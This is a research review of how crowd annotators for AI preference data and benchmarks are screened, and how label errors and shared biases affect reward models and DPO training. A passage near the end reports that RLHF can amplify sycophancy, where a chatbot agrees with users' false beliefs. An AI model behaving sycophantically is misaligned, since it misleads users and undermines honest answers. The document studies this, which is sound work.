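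Most of what outsiders know about screening at the largest developers dates from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis reviewed the published documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only the early reports on GPT, Claude and Llama explain in any detail how the company found and tested its annotators.

OpenAI published nothing further on the subject with GPT-4 or the later models in the survey, up to GPT-5. Anthropic's later reports describe the kinds of task workers do and say that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google mentions considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but doesn't say whether those projects included preference comparisons. The reports on its Gemma models and on Alibaba's Qwen models don't discuss how annotators were chosen.

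Chalkidis suggests several reasons. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage, their reports now concentrate on new capabilities, and AI models supply more of the feedback. The methods may also have changed too little to seem worth describing. Readers can't tell from these documents whether the annotators behind a current model took a test like InstructGPT's, a test like Llama 2's or none. Open datasets and benchmarks provide better evidence of recent practice, since their builders have more reason to show that their labels are sound.

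### Screening for care when people should disagree

Meta's researchers built Community Alignment, the preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, to record how preferences differ among people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators were instructed to rely on their own opinion and ignore what they thought the company might value. The researchers needed a way to screen annotators that didn't depend on agreement, because removing people for disagreeing would have discarded the differences they were trying to measure.

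The researchers instead tested whether annotators were careful. Every annotator first completed ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns. About 9.4% of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, for example, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

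At that rate, each person saw slightly less than one attention test on average during training. If the tests were distributed at random, about three-quarters of the annotators saw fewer than two and couldn't have failed twice. The rule would have caught only about 15% of people who picked responses at random.

Having to explain every choice in writing was probably a bigger obstacle to careless annotators. But the auditors read only a random sample of somewhat more than 1,000 conversations, and more than 3,600 people took part. If the sample was close to 1,000, most annotators finished training without an auditor reading any of their explanations.

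The training checks worked better when applied to groups. The researchers put annotators from the same country and language into queues of 500, and a queue could start the main task only after its annotators had together passed at least 85% of their attention tests, the same threshold as for their explanations. This protects the dataset against a batch of people who have misunderstood the task, or a vendor that has recruited badly. But it can let through a few careless people in a good queue, and it makes careful people in a bad one wait.

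Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 annotators for failing several quality or performance checks, equal to about a tenth of the number who took part. They say they concentrated on giving people more guidance. They don't break the removals down by cause, so it isn't clear which check led to the most removals.

The screen also selected for English, which had little to do with the preferences being collected. The vendor required some English everywhere because the instructions were in English and its managers needed to read the explanations. An Italian who could compare Italian answers well but couldn't explain the choice in English could not take part.

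### Small panels for benchmarks

Unlike Community Alignment, benchmarks usually need one correct answer per question, so their builders look for annotators who will agree on it.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can choose the most appropriate action in everyday situations filmed from one person's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to weigh helping against keeping a safe distance. The researchers paid 350 people on Prolific $1 each to take a screening task. About 115 (33%) passed, and 90 of them did the main work, completing 3,095 annotations at $0.40 each. The screening payments were more than a fifth of the roughly $1,600 paid to workers in total.

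The screening looked for people who followed instructions, understood the terminology, could identify the best action and its justification, and could write suitable ones themselves. Following instructions mainly takes care, while writing actions and justifications mainly takes skill. Identifying the best action is harder to classify, because someone has to decide which action is most appropriate before marking any answer wrong. In practice, this requirement selects people who share the researchers' sense of good manners. Rezaei and colleagues give no pass mark and don't say which requirement the other 67% failed to meet.

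They then selected the questions in much the same way. Two annotators had to agree on the best action, and either could write a new one if none of the options was right. The researchers reconciled or rejected the remaining cases, which cut the number of samples by half. A further round of expert review removed 15% of the rest. On the final benchmark, people scored 92.4% and the best AI model at the time scored 53.7%.

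The human score is high partly because the researchers had dropped many of the questions on which people disagreed. The models answered the same questions, so this doesn't explain away the gap. But 92.4% doesn't measure how often people agree about manners in general.

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) used an even stricter test. The benchmark contains 1,648 videos to measure whether AI models can see an accident or attack coming. Three researchers with experience of this kind of analysis first labelled 60 videos independently, then discussed their disagreements and rewrote the guidelines. For instance, when a car drifted slowly out of its lane, they had disagreed about whether the danger began with the first small deviation or only as the car neared another. They settled on the earliest moment at which a reasonable observer would see a raised risk. After these revisions,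 they reached 96% consensus.

Next, they checked that people outside the team could follow the guidelines. After three hours of training, two undergraduates labelled 20 of the videos. They matched the experts on every judgment of whether a video showed a risk, and their timings were off by fewer than four frames on average.

Luo and colleagues turned to Mechanical Turk, which was still open at the time, only after that. Each worker labelled 50 of the videos that the experts had already labelled. Seven workers qualified to stay by meeting the required level of agreement with the experts, which was more than 98% on the categorical labels and more than 90% on the timings and descriptions of visible warning signs.

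If each of the 50 videos had one yes-or-no risk label, as the guidelines suggest, workers had to label all 50 correctly to score above 98%, because 49 correct is exactly 98%. A worker who matched the experts 98% of the time in the long run would have had only about a 36% chance of passing. The standard also looks stricter than the experts' own 96% consensus, unless the researchers left the disputed videos out of the test.

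Such a test selects strongly for workers who agree with the experts, and passing it also takes skill and sustained care. It suits a benchmark where most videos have a clear answer, but would make little sense for preference comparisons, where even the researchers would fail it.

Luo and colleagues don't report how many workers attempted the test, so the seven could be most of those who tried or a tiny fraction. They also don't say how close a timing had to be to count as agreement, or how they compared free-text descriptions, so another laboratory repeating the screening would have to set its own rules for both.

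## Do selected workers give more reliable answers?

The workers who failed the *RiskCueBench* test never labelled the remaining videos, so nobody knows how much worse the labels would have been if Luo and colleagues had kept everyone. To find out whether selection makes answers more reliable, researchers have to give the same task to selected and unselected workers and compare the results.

The answer depends largely on how a study measures reliability. Some studies count how many attention checks each group of workers passes, some calculate how often its members agree with each other, and a few compare its answers with the correct ones. A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Many of the experiments used Mechanical Turk, so their results describe a workforce that requesters can no longer hire there.

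### How the approval rate lost its value

In 2014, the approval rate looked like a good filter. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments from that year as its benchmark. One experiment compared 458 American workers whose approval rates were above 95% with 236 whose rates were lower. Among those who saw attention checks, 2.6% of high-approval workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9% of low-approval workers. One check asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and 16.4% of low-approval workers said they had. Adding attention checks did not improve the data from high-approval workers.

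In a second experiment that year, the researchers recruited 537 high-approval workers in less than two days, but found only 30 with approval rates below 90% in ten days, even after they raised the pay. If so few active workers had low rates, setting a minimum rate excluded almost nobody.

Approval rates may not identify careless workers, because requesters hardly ever rejected work. Hauser and colleagues report that 49% of the researchers who used CloudResearch's tools had never rejected a submission, and another 38% had rejected less than 1%. Across 40 million submissions, the rejection rate was 0.5%, although studies of survey data typically find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor. If 10% of submissions were careless and every rejection went to one of them, requesters would have rejected one careless submission in 20. A worker who was careless every time would then have had an approval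 rate of about 95%, which is the usual cutoff.

CloudResearch sorted about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers into an approved group and a blocked group, using its own test questions, technical signs such as suspicious locations, and researchers' lists of workers to exclude. Hauser and colleagues gave the same survey to 300 people from each group and to 300 from a standard sample, whose members needed only a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks. Everyone received $1.25.

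| | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Common-sense puzzles solved, out of 3 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Named an implausible price for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers against instructions | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

The differences were large enough to change a study's conclusions. People will usually pay more for a soda from a fancy resort than for the same soda from a run-down grocery store. The approved and standard groups showed this effect but the blocked group did not, so a researcher who recruited blocked workers might have concluded that the effect doesn't exist.

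Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, which had a commercial interest in the result. Some of the approved group's advantage came from how the company had sorted workers, since it partly used questions that measure data quality, and the survey then measured data quality again. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the approved group also did better on reading and reasoning.

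Hauser and colleagues call the approval system "useless now", which goes a little further than their data. They showed that requiring a 95% approval rate let in many people who gave poor answers, but they had no group of workers with low approval rates, so they couldn't test whether such workers were worse.

### The same survey on three platforms

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, tested the filter more directly. His survey contained 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively, but they correlate positively when people choose the same response all the way down the page. He gave the survey to two Mechanical Turk samples, one unfiltered and one limited to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval rates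 above 95%, and to samples from Connect and Prolific. Everyone received $1.15.

| Sample | People | Pairs with a significant positive correlation | The same, after removing people who failed basic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no filter | 400 | 26 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Mechanical Turk, filtered | 600 | 26 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Connect | 100 | 0 of 27 | not tested |
| Prolific | 100 | 0 of 27 | not tested |

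For the two statements about talking, the correlation was −0.56 on Connect, 0.46 on unfiltered Mechanical Turk and 0.27 with the filter. By a rough calculation, careless workers would have made up about 65% of the unfiltered sample and 53% of the filtered one. This assumes that careful workers on Mechanical Turk answered like those on Connect, that careless ones gave both statements the same response, and that the two groups had similar averages and spread.

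By that measure, the filter helped a little. But 61% of the filtered sample failed Kay's basic checks, compared with 47% of the unfiltered one. He collected the two samples seven months apart, so the workforce may have changed, but a requester who relied on the filter would still have got very poor data.

The checks didn't make the data reliable either. They caught people who answered in under two seconds per item, gave the same response to more than half the survey in a row, or missed at least two of four instructions to choose a particular response. Among the filtered workers who remained, the correlation between the statements about talking was 0.02, when it should have been clearly negative. Evidently, many people who passed still weren't answering properly.

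How a platform compares with others can also change within a few years. *Collecting Online Survey Data* (2020) compared 760 people from Mechanical Turk with 1,110 from a professional survey panel. The Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to finish the survey and to pass questions testing whether they had taken in the material. A requester choosing a platform should therefore look for recent evidence, preferably from the kind of task she plans to post.

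### Were Masters worth the extra fee?

Amazon charged requesters an extra 5% to restrict a task to Masters, which Anthropic did for its early assistant. Loepp and Kelly (2020) had already asked, in *Distinction without a difference?*, whether the type of worker a requester hired made any difference.

Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, surveyed 309 workers and found that those who said they were Masters gave less consistent answers than the rest. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people's answers to related questions fit together. Alpha was 0.34 for Masters and 0.76 for the others on a ten-question self-esteem scale, and 0.73 and 0.82 respectively on ten questions about positive mood.

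A person who agrees with everything gives contradictory answers on the self-esteem scale, where some questions are worded in the opposite direction, but looks consistent on the mood questions, which are all worded in the same direction. The much larger gap on self-esteem suggests that many of the self-declared Masters were agreeing with whatever they read.

But workers who agree with everything will also say yes when asked whether they are Masters. About half the sample claimed to be Masters, although, according to CloudResearch's *Selecting Worker Requirements*, most workers on the platform weren't. Nearly a fifth of those who claimed it had used Mechanical Turk for less than six months. Trenge and Griffith's results may therefore describe people who claim to be Masters more than actual Masters. The survey also paid only 12 cents for about five minutes' work, which gave workers little reason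 to answer carefully.

Two earlier studies that Trenge and Griffith summarise found no advantage for Masters on a personality questionnaire or a test of cognitive ability. CloudResearch also told its customers that there was no evidence Masters were worth the extra fee for basic surveys. These findings all concern surveys, and experience may matter more in long conversations with a chatbot.

### A strict test that produced agreement

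A requester can set her own test instead of relying on a platform's record. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried this in *A Needle in a Haystack* with people who rate machine-written summaries. They began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who each had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Yet 62 of them failed an attention check that told them, in highlighted text, to ignore the task and select particular answers.

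In the first test, workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the article. Only 26 workers passed the attention check and made at most one mistake. They then did ten longer tasks, which took about an hour in total and had no pass mark. The 12 who finished all ten joined the allow list, so this second stage selected for stamina rather than skill.

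For the main comparison, workers rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the 12 selected workers completed all 30 tasks, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.534. Among 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements, it was 0.080. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the selected workers did 30 tasks each and the others about two. But a gap this wide suggests the test removed a lot of random answering.

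Zhang and colleagues also tried filtering the unselected workers' data afterwards. Keeping only people who had taken long enough to read the text and had done at least three tasks barely changed the agreement. Keeping the top fifth of workers by competence score from the MACE model raised it to 0.380. A stricter cutoff raised it to 0.754, higher than the selected workers' agreement, but that figure rests on little data, because only 18 of the 30 tasks still had answers, with an average of 1.2 workers on each.

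Next, they compared each group's scores on 50 of the questions with experts' scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.03 for the selected workers. It was 0.10 for the workers MACE had picked and 0.08 for another eight the team had recruited through CloudResearch. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest of the three AI models they tried, reached 0.83.

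These estimates are very uncertain. For the selected workers, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so their scores could have agreed fairly well with the experts' or tended in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct answers.

The experts agreed with one another about as much as the selected workers did, at 0.52. The selected workers' scores also correlated significantly with those of the CloudResearch workers. One explanation is that both sets of workers understood the rating scale the same way and the experts understood it differently. If so, choosing workers who agree more would not have helped, but better instructions might have. Zhang and colleagues also point to the need for clear standards, citing Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer's 2021 paper on the perils of using Mechanical Turk to evaluate open-ended text.

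Requesters have since used similar tests on other platforms. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares people with language models at marking errors in text. For that study, 230 people on Prolific who already had approval rates above 99% took a qualification task, and 50 of them (22%) went on to the main task. That share is far higher than Zhang's 6%, but a pass rate doesn't show whether a test excluded the right people.

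### Agreement and accuracy in recent studies

Researchers can also raise agreement by deleting the answers of people who disagree. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long everyday events last, required an approval rate above 95% and collected five answers per task. The researchers then deleted all the answers from the worker with the lowest MACE score and recalculated the agreement, repeating this for each batch until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. Because they deleted answers until they reached that figure, it is little evidence of how reliable the original workers were. If most of the workers shared a mistake, the procedure could also have removed the ones who were right.

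Low agreement doesn't have to mean wrong answers. Suppose three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Any two of them will agree only 68% of the time, but the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) recruited proficient German speakers on Prolific to label TikTok comments for a study of hate speech. Pairs of workers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.47. Yet the majority label matched an expert's on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more (0.65) than the workers agreed with each other, as one would expect if their errors scattered around the expert's answer. Dismissing this group for its low agreement would have meant losing good labels.

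Preference comparisons rarely have a known correct answer. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) used pairs in which one answer was deliberately made worse. An AI system wrote a correct answer to a question about a collection of videos, then made worse versions by adding visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. When people compared 152 pairs of these answers, they chose the answer intended to be better 93.0% of the time, and their agreement with each other was 0.781. Other requesters could use such pairs to compare screened and unscreened workers, at least on factual errors, but not on tone or style, where there may be no better answer.

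Workers can also be selected for specialist knowledge, but its value varies even within one task. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained experts and lay people rated AI-written emotional support on three qualities: "soothe", "reframe" and "endorse".

| Quality | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 |
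| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 |

On the first two, the experts shared a standard that lay people only partly followed. On the third, the experts hardly agreed among themselves, so a requester who hired one would have got an opinion that another might well reject. The figures also somewhat overstate how well individual lay raters would do, because averaging smooths out personal quirks. All the figures come from only 60 replies.

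Crowd workers' labels can also differ a lot from those of the human coders a published paper relies on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the coders on texts from 14 papers. Average agreement with the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.199 for crowd workers and 0.329 for language models. The language models were closer to the coders for 11 of the 14 papers. The coders may have had more practice than the crowd workers with the papers' definitions.

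When most workers are already good, removing the worst may change little. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car advertisements with labelled features, used a language model's labels to check 44 annotator accounts. The researchers removed two accounts whose owners had clearly misread the task. Agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, and agreement among people did not change. The two accounts had supplied only 30 of the 5,440 records, and the researchers replaced those with the model's own labels, so agreement with the model was almost bound to rise.

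### Selection, training or pay?

Studies of worker selection often change several things at once. A requester may test applicants, teach those who pass, send them feedback and pay them more, then attribute the improvement to the test alone.

The cause is hard to identify. Suppose half the applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, an average of 75%. Those who pass the ten-item test described earlier, with its pass mark of eight, will average about 85%, though nobody has learned anything. A training course that improved every applicant could produce the same rise. The difference matters for planning, because a requester who relies on selection needs a steady supply of applicants, while one who can train people needs far fewer.

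*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that removes at least some of the confusion by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing reading-comprehension questions. All the workers had approval rates of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and the researchers aimed to pay every group at least $15 an hour.

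Workers in the first group wrote questions, and those in the second also explained them. The other two groups began with a tutorial, then went through three rounds of writing. After each round, workers received feedback, and only the best 80% continued. In one of these groups, experts graded every round. In the other, experts graded the first round and the best workers graded the later ones.

The researchers wanted questions that people could answer and AI models could not. The table shows how far two models fell short of human accuracy on questions that all the human checkers answered the same way.

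| Group | Gap for RoBERTa, in points | Gap for UnifiedQA, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Writing with explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Training, graded mostly by workers | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, graded by experts | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Asking for explanations didn't help, and about half of the explanations the researchers sampled were copies or near-copies of others. Training and selection worked much better when experts did the grading. Agreement on the grades was 0.65 among experts and 0.33 among workers. In the group that workers mostly graded, the questions became harder mainly after the first round, the only one that experts graded. A requester who lets her best workers do the selecting can therefore lose much of the benefit of selection.

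Checkers agreed less on questions written by the expert-graded group (0.67) than on questions from the group that only wrote (0.81). The expert-graded group's questions were harder, so checkers made more mistakes on them. A requester who ranked the groups by agreement would have favored the group that wrote the easiest questions.

The harder questions were also not clearly better for training. Nangia and colleagues trained a model on each group's questions in turn, and no set gave substantively better results on the others. Each set contained only about 1,500 questions, which may be too few to show a difference. Questions from the expert-graded group cost $3.76 each, not counting the experts' time, compared with $1.75 for writing only.

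Pay cannot explain the differences in this trial, since all the groups had the same minimum rate. It also cannot easily explain the differences between groups in Hauser's study or between platforms in Kay's, because each study paid everyone the same amount. But none of the three varied pay, so they can't show what would happen if a requester offered half as much. Nangia and colleagues see their own good results as weak evidence for paying well.

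The effects of selection and training are still hard to separate, because the workers who reached the final round had survived several cuts and had also received several rounds of feedback. To separate them, a researcher would have to train one group without removing anyone and remove workers from another group without training them. In the earlier example of *VQA Therapy*, all 20 workers eventually passed after feedback, which suggests that training alone can help a good deal when people are willing to learn, though it probably helps less when they aren't reading the questions.

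Combining results from many published projects might help, but most papers leave out the necessary details. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language research from 2018 to 2025. They extracted the details with an AI model, which matched human-checked labels about as closely as two people matched each other. The papers explained how researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and described the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, but they mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%.

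Researchers may train annotators without reporting it, so a reader who finds good agreement in a paper usually can't tell whether the researchers chose good annotators or taught them. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Papers that use people to evaluate AI models give fewer details than those that build datasets, and often omit recruitment, training and quality control. This gap lasted throughout the period, even as such evaluations became much more common after 2022.

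## How much does unreliable feedback harm the trained model?

More accurate labels don't always make a noticeably better model. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so some errors largely cancel out, but others remain however many labels the requester buys.

### What random flips do to a comparison

As before, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The formula uses exp because e now stands for the flip rate, the share of comparisons recorded the wrong way round.

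Suppose every comparison has the same chance e of ending up the wrong way round. A can then win in the data in two ways. Either the person preferred A and the label is right, with probability p(1 − e), or the person preferred B and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding these gives

recorded win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If people prefer A 60% of the time and e is 20%, A's recorded win rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2, or 56%.

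As long as e is below 50%, random flips move every win rate towards 50% but never past it. With enough data, the reward model still ranks A above B, but by a smaller margin. A's lead is 0.24 points at a 56% win rate, compared with 0.41 at 60%.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Flipped labels shrink A's margin over an even split to (1 − 2e) times its true size, from 10 percentage points to 6 in the example. The chance variation in a win rate falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so close comparisons need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. If A's true win rate is 60%, the measured rate is two standard errors above 50% after about 100 judgments with accurate labels, or about 280 with 20% of labels flipped.

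| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with accurate data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for training a language model on flipped comparisons, under simplifying assumptions about the model.

A worker who clicks at random is right half the time. If such workers supply 20% of the labels and everyone else is accurate, the flip rate is only 10%.

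Estimates of the flip rate in real datasets vary widely. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite a range of 19% to 37% for crowd workers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 1.4% in one public dataset, 39% in Anthropic's conversations and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences. The 48% figure can't be a rate of random flips, because even a perfect reward model would then match only 52% of the labels, and Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matched about 74%. Estimates like these probably count honest disagreement as error.

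### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and workers choose the longer one 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the requester measures a win rate of 55%, give or take 5 points, and with 10,000 labels the margin shrinks to half a point. The extra labels give a more precise estimate of the workers' preference for length, and the reward model learns that preference as if it were quality.

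The same applies to confidence bias, which *BiasReducer* (2026) defines as a preference for assertive language even when the confidence doesn't reflect correctness. Measuring agreement between raters won't reveal such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that working conditions can also push many raters in the same direction at once.

Optimisation can then turn a slight bias into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Suppose workers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives such answers a lead of 0.2 points, and the chatbot starts out agreeing with false beliefs in 20% of its answers. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

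exp(β × 0.2)

where β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. With β at 1, the chatbot agrees 23% of the time. With β at 10, it agrees 65% of the time, even though the workers' preference never rose above 55%.

The general condition that Shapira and colleagues derive is more complicated because real answers vary in score. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement. If a chatbot almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, there is little sycophancy for training to amplify.

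Length has a similar history. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that the answers people choose tend to be longer and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length. Correcting for this skew can also do harm, because people sometimes want the longer answer. Two published corrections made reward models depend less on length, but lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Newer reward models may already overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older model rewarded padding in correct answers to school mathematics questions, while some of the best recent models penalised it.

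Better workers wouldn't remove all of these biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people and found that the models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favoured agreement about as much.

Some shared errors are harmless because they don't depend on what the answers contain. For example, every worker might call a slight preference a strong one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) moved labels by one step on a scale of preference strength. Even with every label moved, the reward models scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.84 for the original data. This was because the training method learned the position of each step.

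### Experiments with flipped labels

To measure the effect of errors, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues, at Google, treated a large reward model's choices as correct, added errors to them, and trained a smaller language model on the result. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons and doesn't need a separate reward model. They then counted how often the model's answers after this training beat its answers from before.

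When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This may be because, as the table of labels needed shows, going from 20% to 30% wrong roughly doubles the number of labels required, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

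Newer models show a similar decline. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's conversations and in a set of summaries, trained two small models from the Llama and Qwen families, and had GPT-5 judge the results. With ordinary DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered win rates by 5 to 9 points, and flipping 40% lowered them by 16 to 19.

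These flips came on top of errors already in the data. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping another 20% at random would bring the error rate to 32%, since some flips would correct earlier mistakes. Flipping 40% would bring it to 44%, at which point the labels would be nearly useless.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 answers. For Qwen on Anthropic's conversations, the chosen answer beat the model's default answer 63.4% of the time with the original labels. After they flipped 40% of the labels, it won only 43.9% of the time, so using the default answer would have been better.

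A developer checking the usual accuracy figures might not notice the damage. Wu, who ran the earlier experiment on swapped choices, also trained 56 reward models on Anthropic's conversations with up to half the labels flipped, and tested them on unaltered labels. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But flipping 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for the smaller type of model, and flipping 33% halved it for the larger. The formula predicts roughly this, since random flips shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order.

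The reward models also relied more on answer length. With 30% of labels flipped, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random errors can therefore make a shared bias worse.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that replacing 25% of labels with random ones barely changed benchmark performance. This is less surprising given that a random label is wrong at most about half the time, so the share of flipped labels rose by at most about 12 percentage points. The benchmark also measures accuracy, which Wu found to be insensitive.

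Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels he had flipped, the less the choices improved on a random pick, and with 50% flipped they were no better than random. Every damaged model's scores for its own choices still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

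Gao and Wu disagree about whether it matters which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues found that random errors and errors concentrated on close pairs did about the same harm at the same overall rate. Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal by flipping the closest 30% of pairs, but flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The results may differ because most labels on close pairs were still right in Gao's data, while Wu reversed every one of them, so the model could learn the opposite rule for those pairs. If so, errors from a misunderstanding shared by all the workers would do more harm than the same number of random errors.

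### Removing workers, removing labels or changing the training

The formula for random flips can also help a requester decide whether to remove workers. Suppose 100 workers each give the same number of labels. If 20 of them click at random and the other 80 make no mistakes, the flip rate is 10%, and for close comparisons the data are as useful as labels from 64 accurate workers (100 × 0.8²). Removing the 20 random clickers leaves 80 accurate workers. The requester could wrongly remove 15 of those as well and still have slightly more useful data than by keeping everyone.

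If the 20 weaker workers are wrong only a quarter of the time, keeping everyone is as useful as having 81 accurate workers, while removing the weaker ones leaves 80. Removing workers therefore helps when they are guessing, but not when they are merely below average, at least if their errors are random.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, 2026) kept every worker and estimated each one's error table with a version of the Dawid–Skene model. They used these estimates to decide which answer was better and to give more weight to comparisons on which reliable workers agreed. With 10,461 comparisons from 227 workers, this method raised a Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though the model improved slightly on another benchmark.

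Most of the gain for Llama seems to have come from estimating workers' reliability, because the win rate was 42.5% without that step. But with the estimates, 29% of comparisons were also classed as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote, and ties were left out of training. Simply dropping the comparisons that annotators were least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as the full gain.

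Most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very little, so removing the lowest scorers would have mostly excluded newcomers. Ghafouri and colleagues think excluding inconsistent annotators is most suitable when the problem is confined to identifiable people or items. Otherwise, exclusion may also discard valid judgments.

A requester can also keep all the workers and remove only suspect labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. One of the best used six public reward models and flagged a comparison if more than half of them preferred the answer labeled as rejected. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers.

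| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged comparisons removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged comparisons helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels hurt on three. When Yeh and Li read a sample of the flagged comparisons, many had vague prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. The answers to these prompts were generic or invented, so neither was a good example, whichever one the label preferred. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them made them wrong.

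Voting by several models worked better than relying on one. Using GPT-4o alone to decide what to remove lowered the score on HelpSteer2 to 5.66. Yeh and Li report that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, although on UltraFeedback most of the percentages they tried gave a lower score than the uncleaned data. Reward models did both the voting and the final scoring, so the method may also favour data that reward models in general tend to score highly.

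The third remedy keeps every label and changes the training. If a developer knows the flip rate, she can reverse the earlier formula to recover the true preference:

p = (recorded win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 20% of labels are flipped (e = 20%), a recorded preference of 56% is corrected to 60%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues added this kind of correction to DPO and tested it on writing positive film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean data. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, which made the task easier than learning from most preference data.

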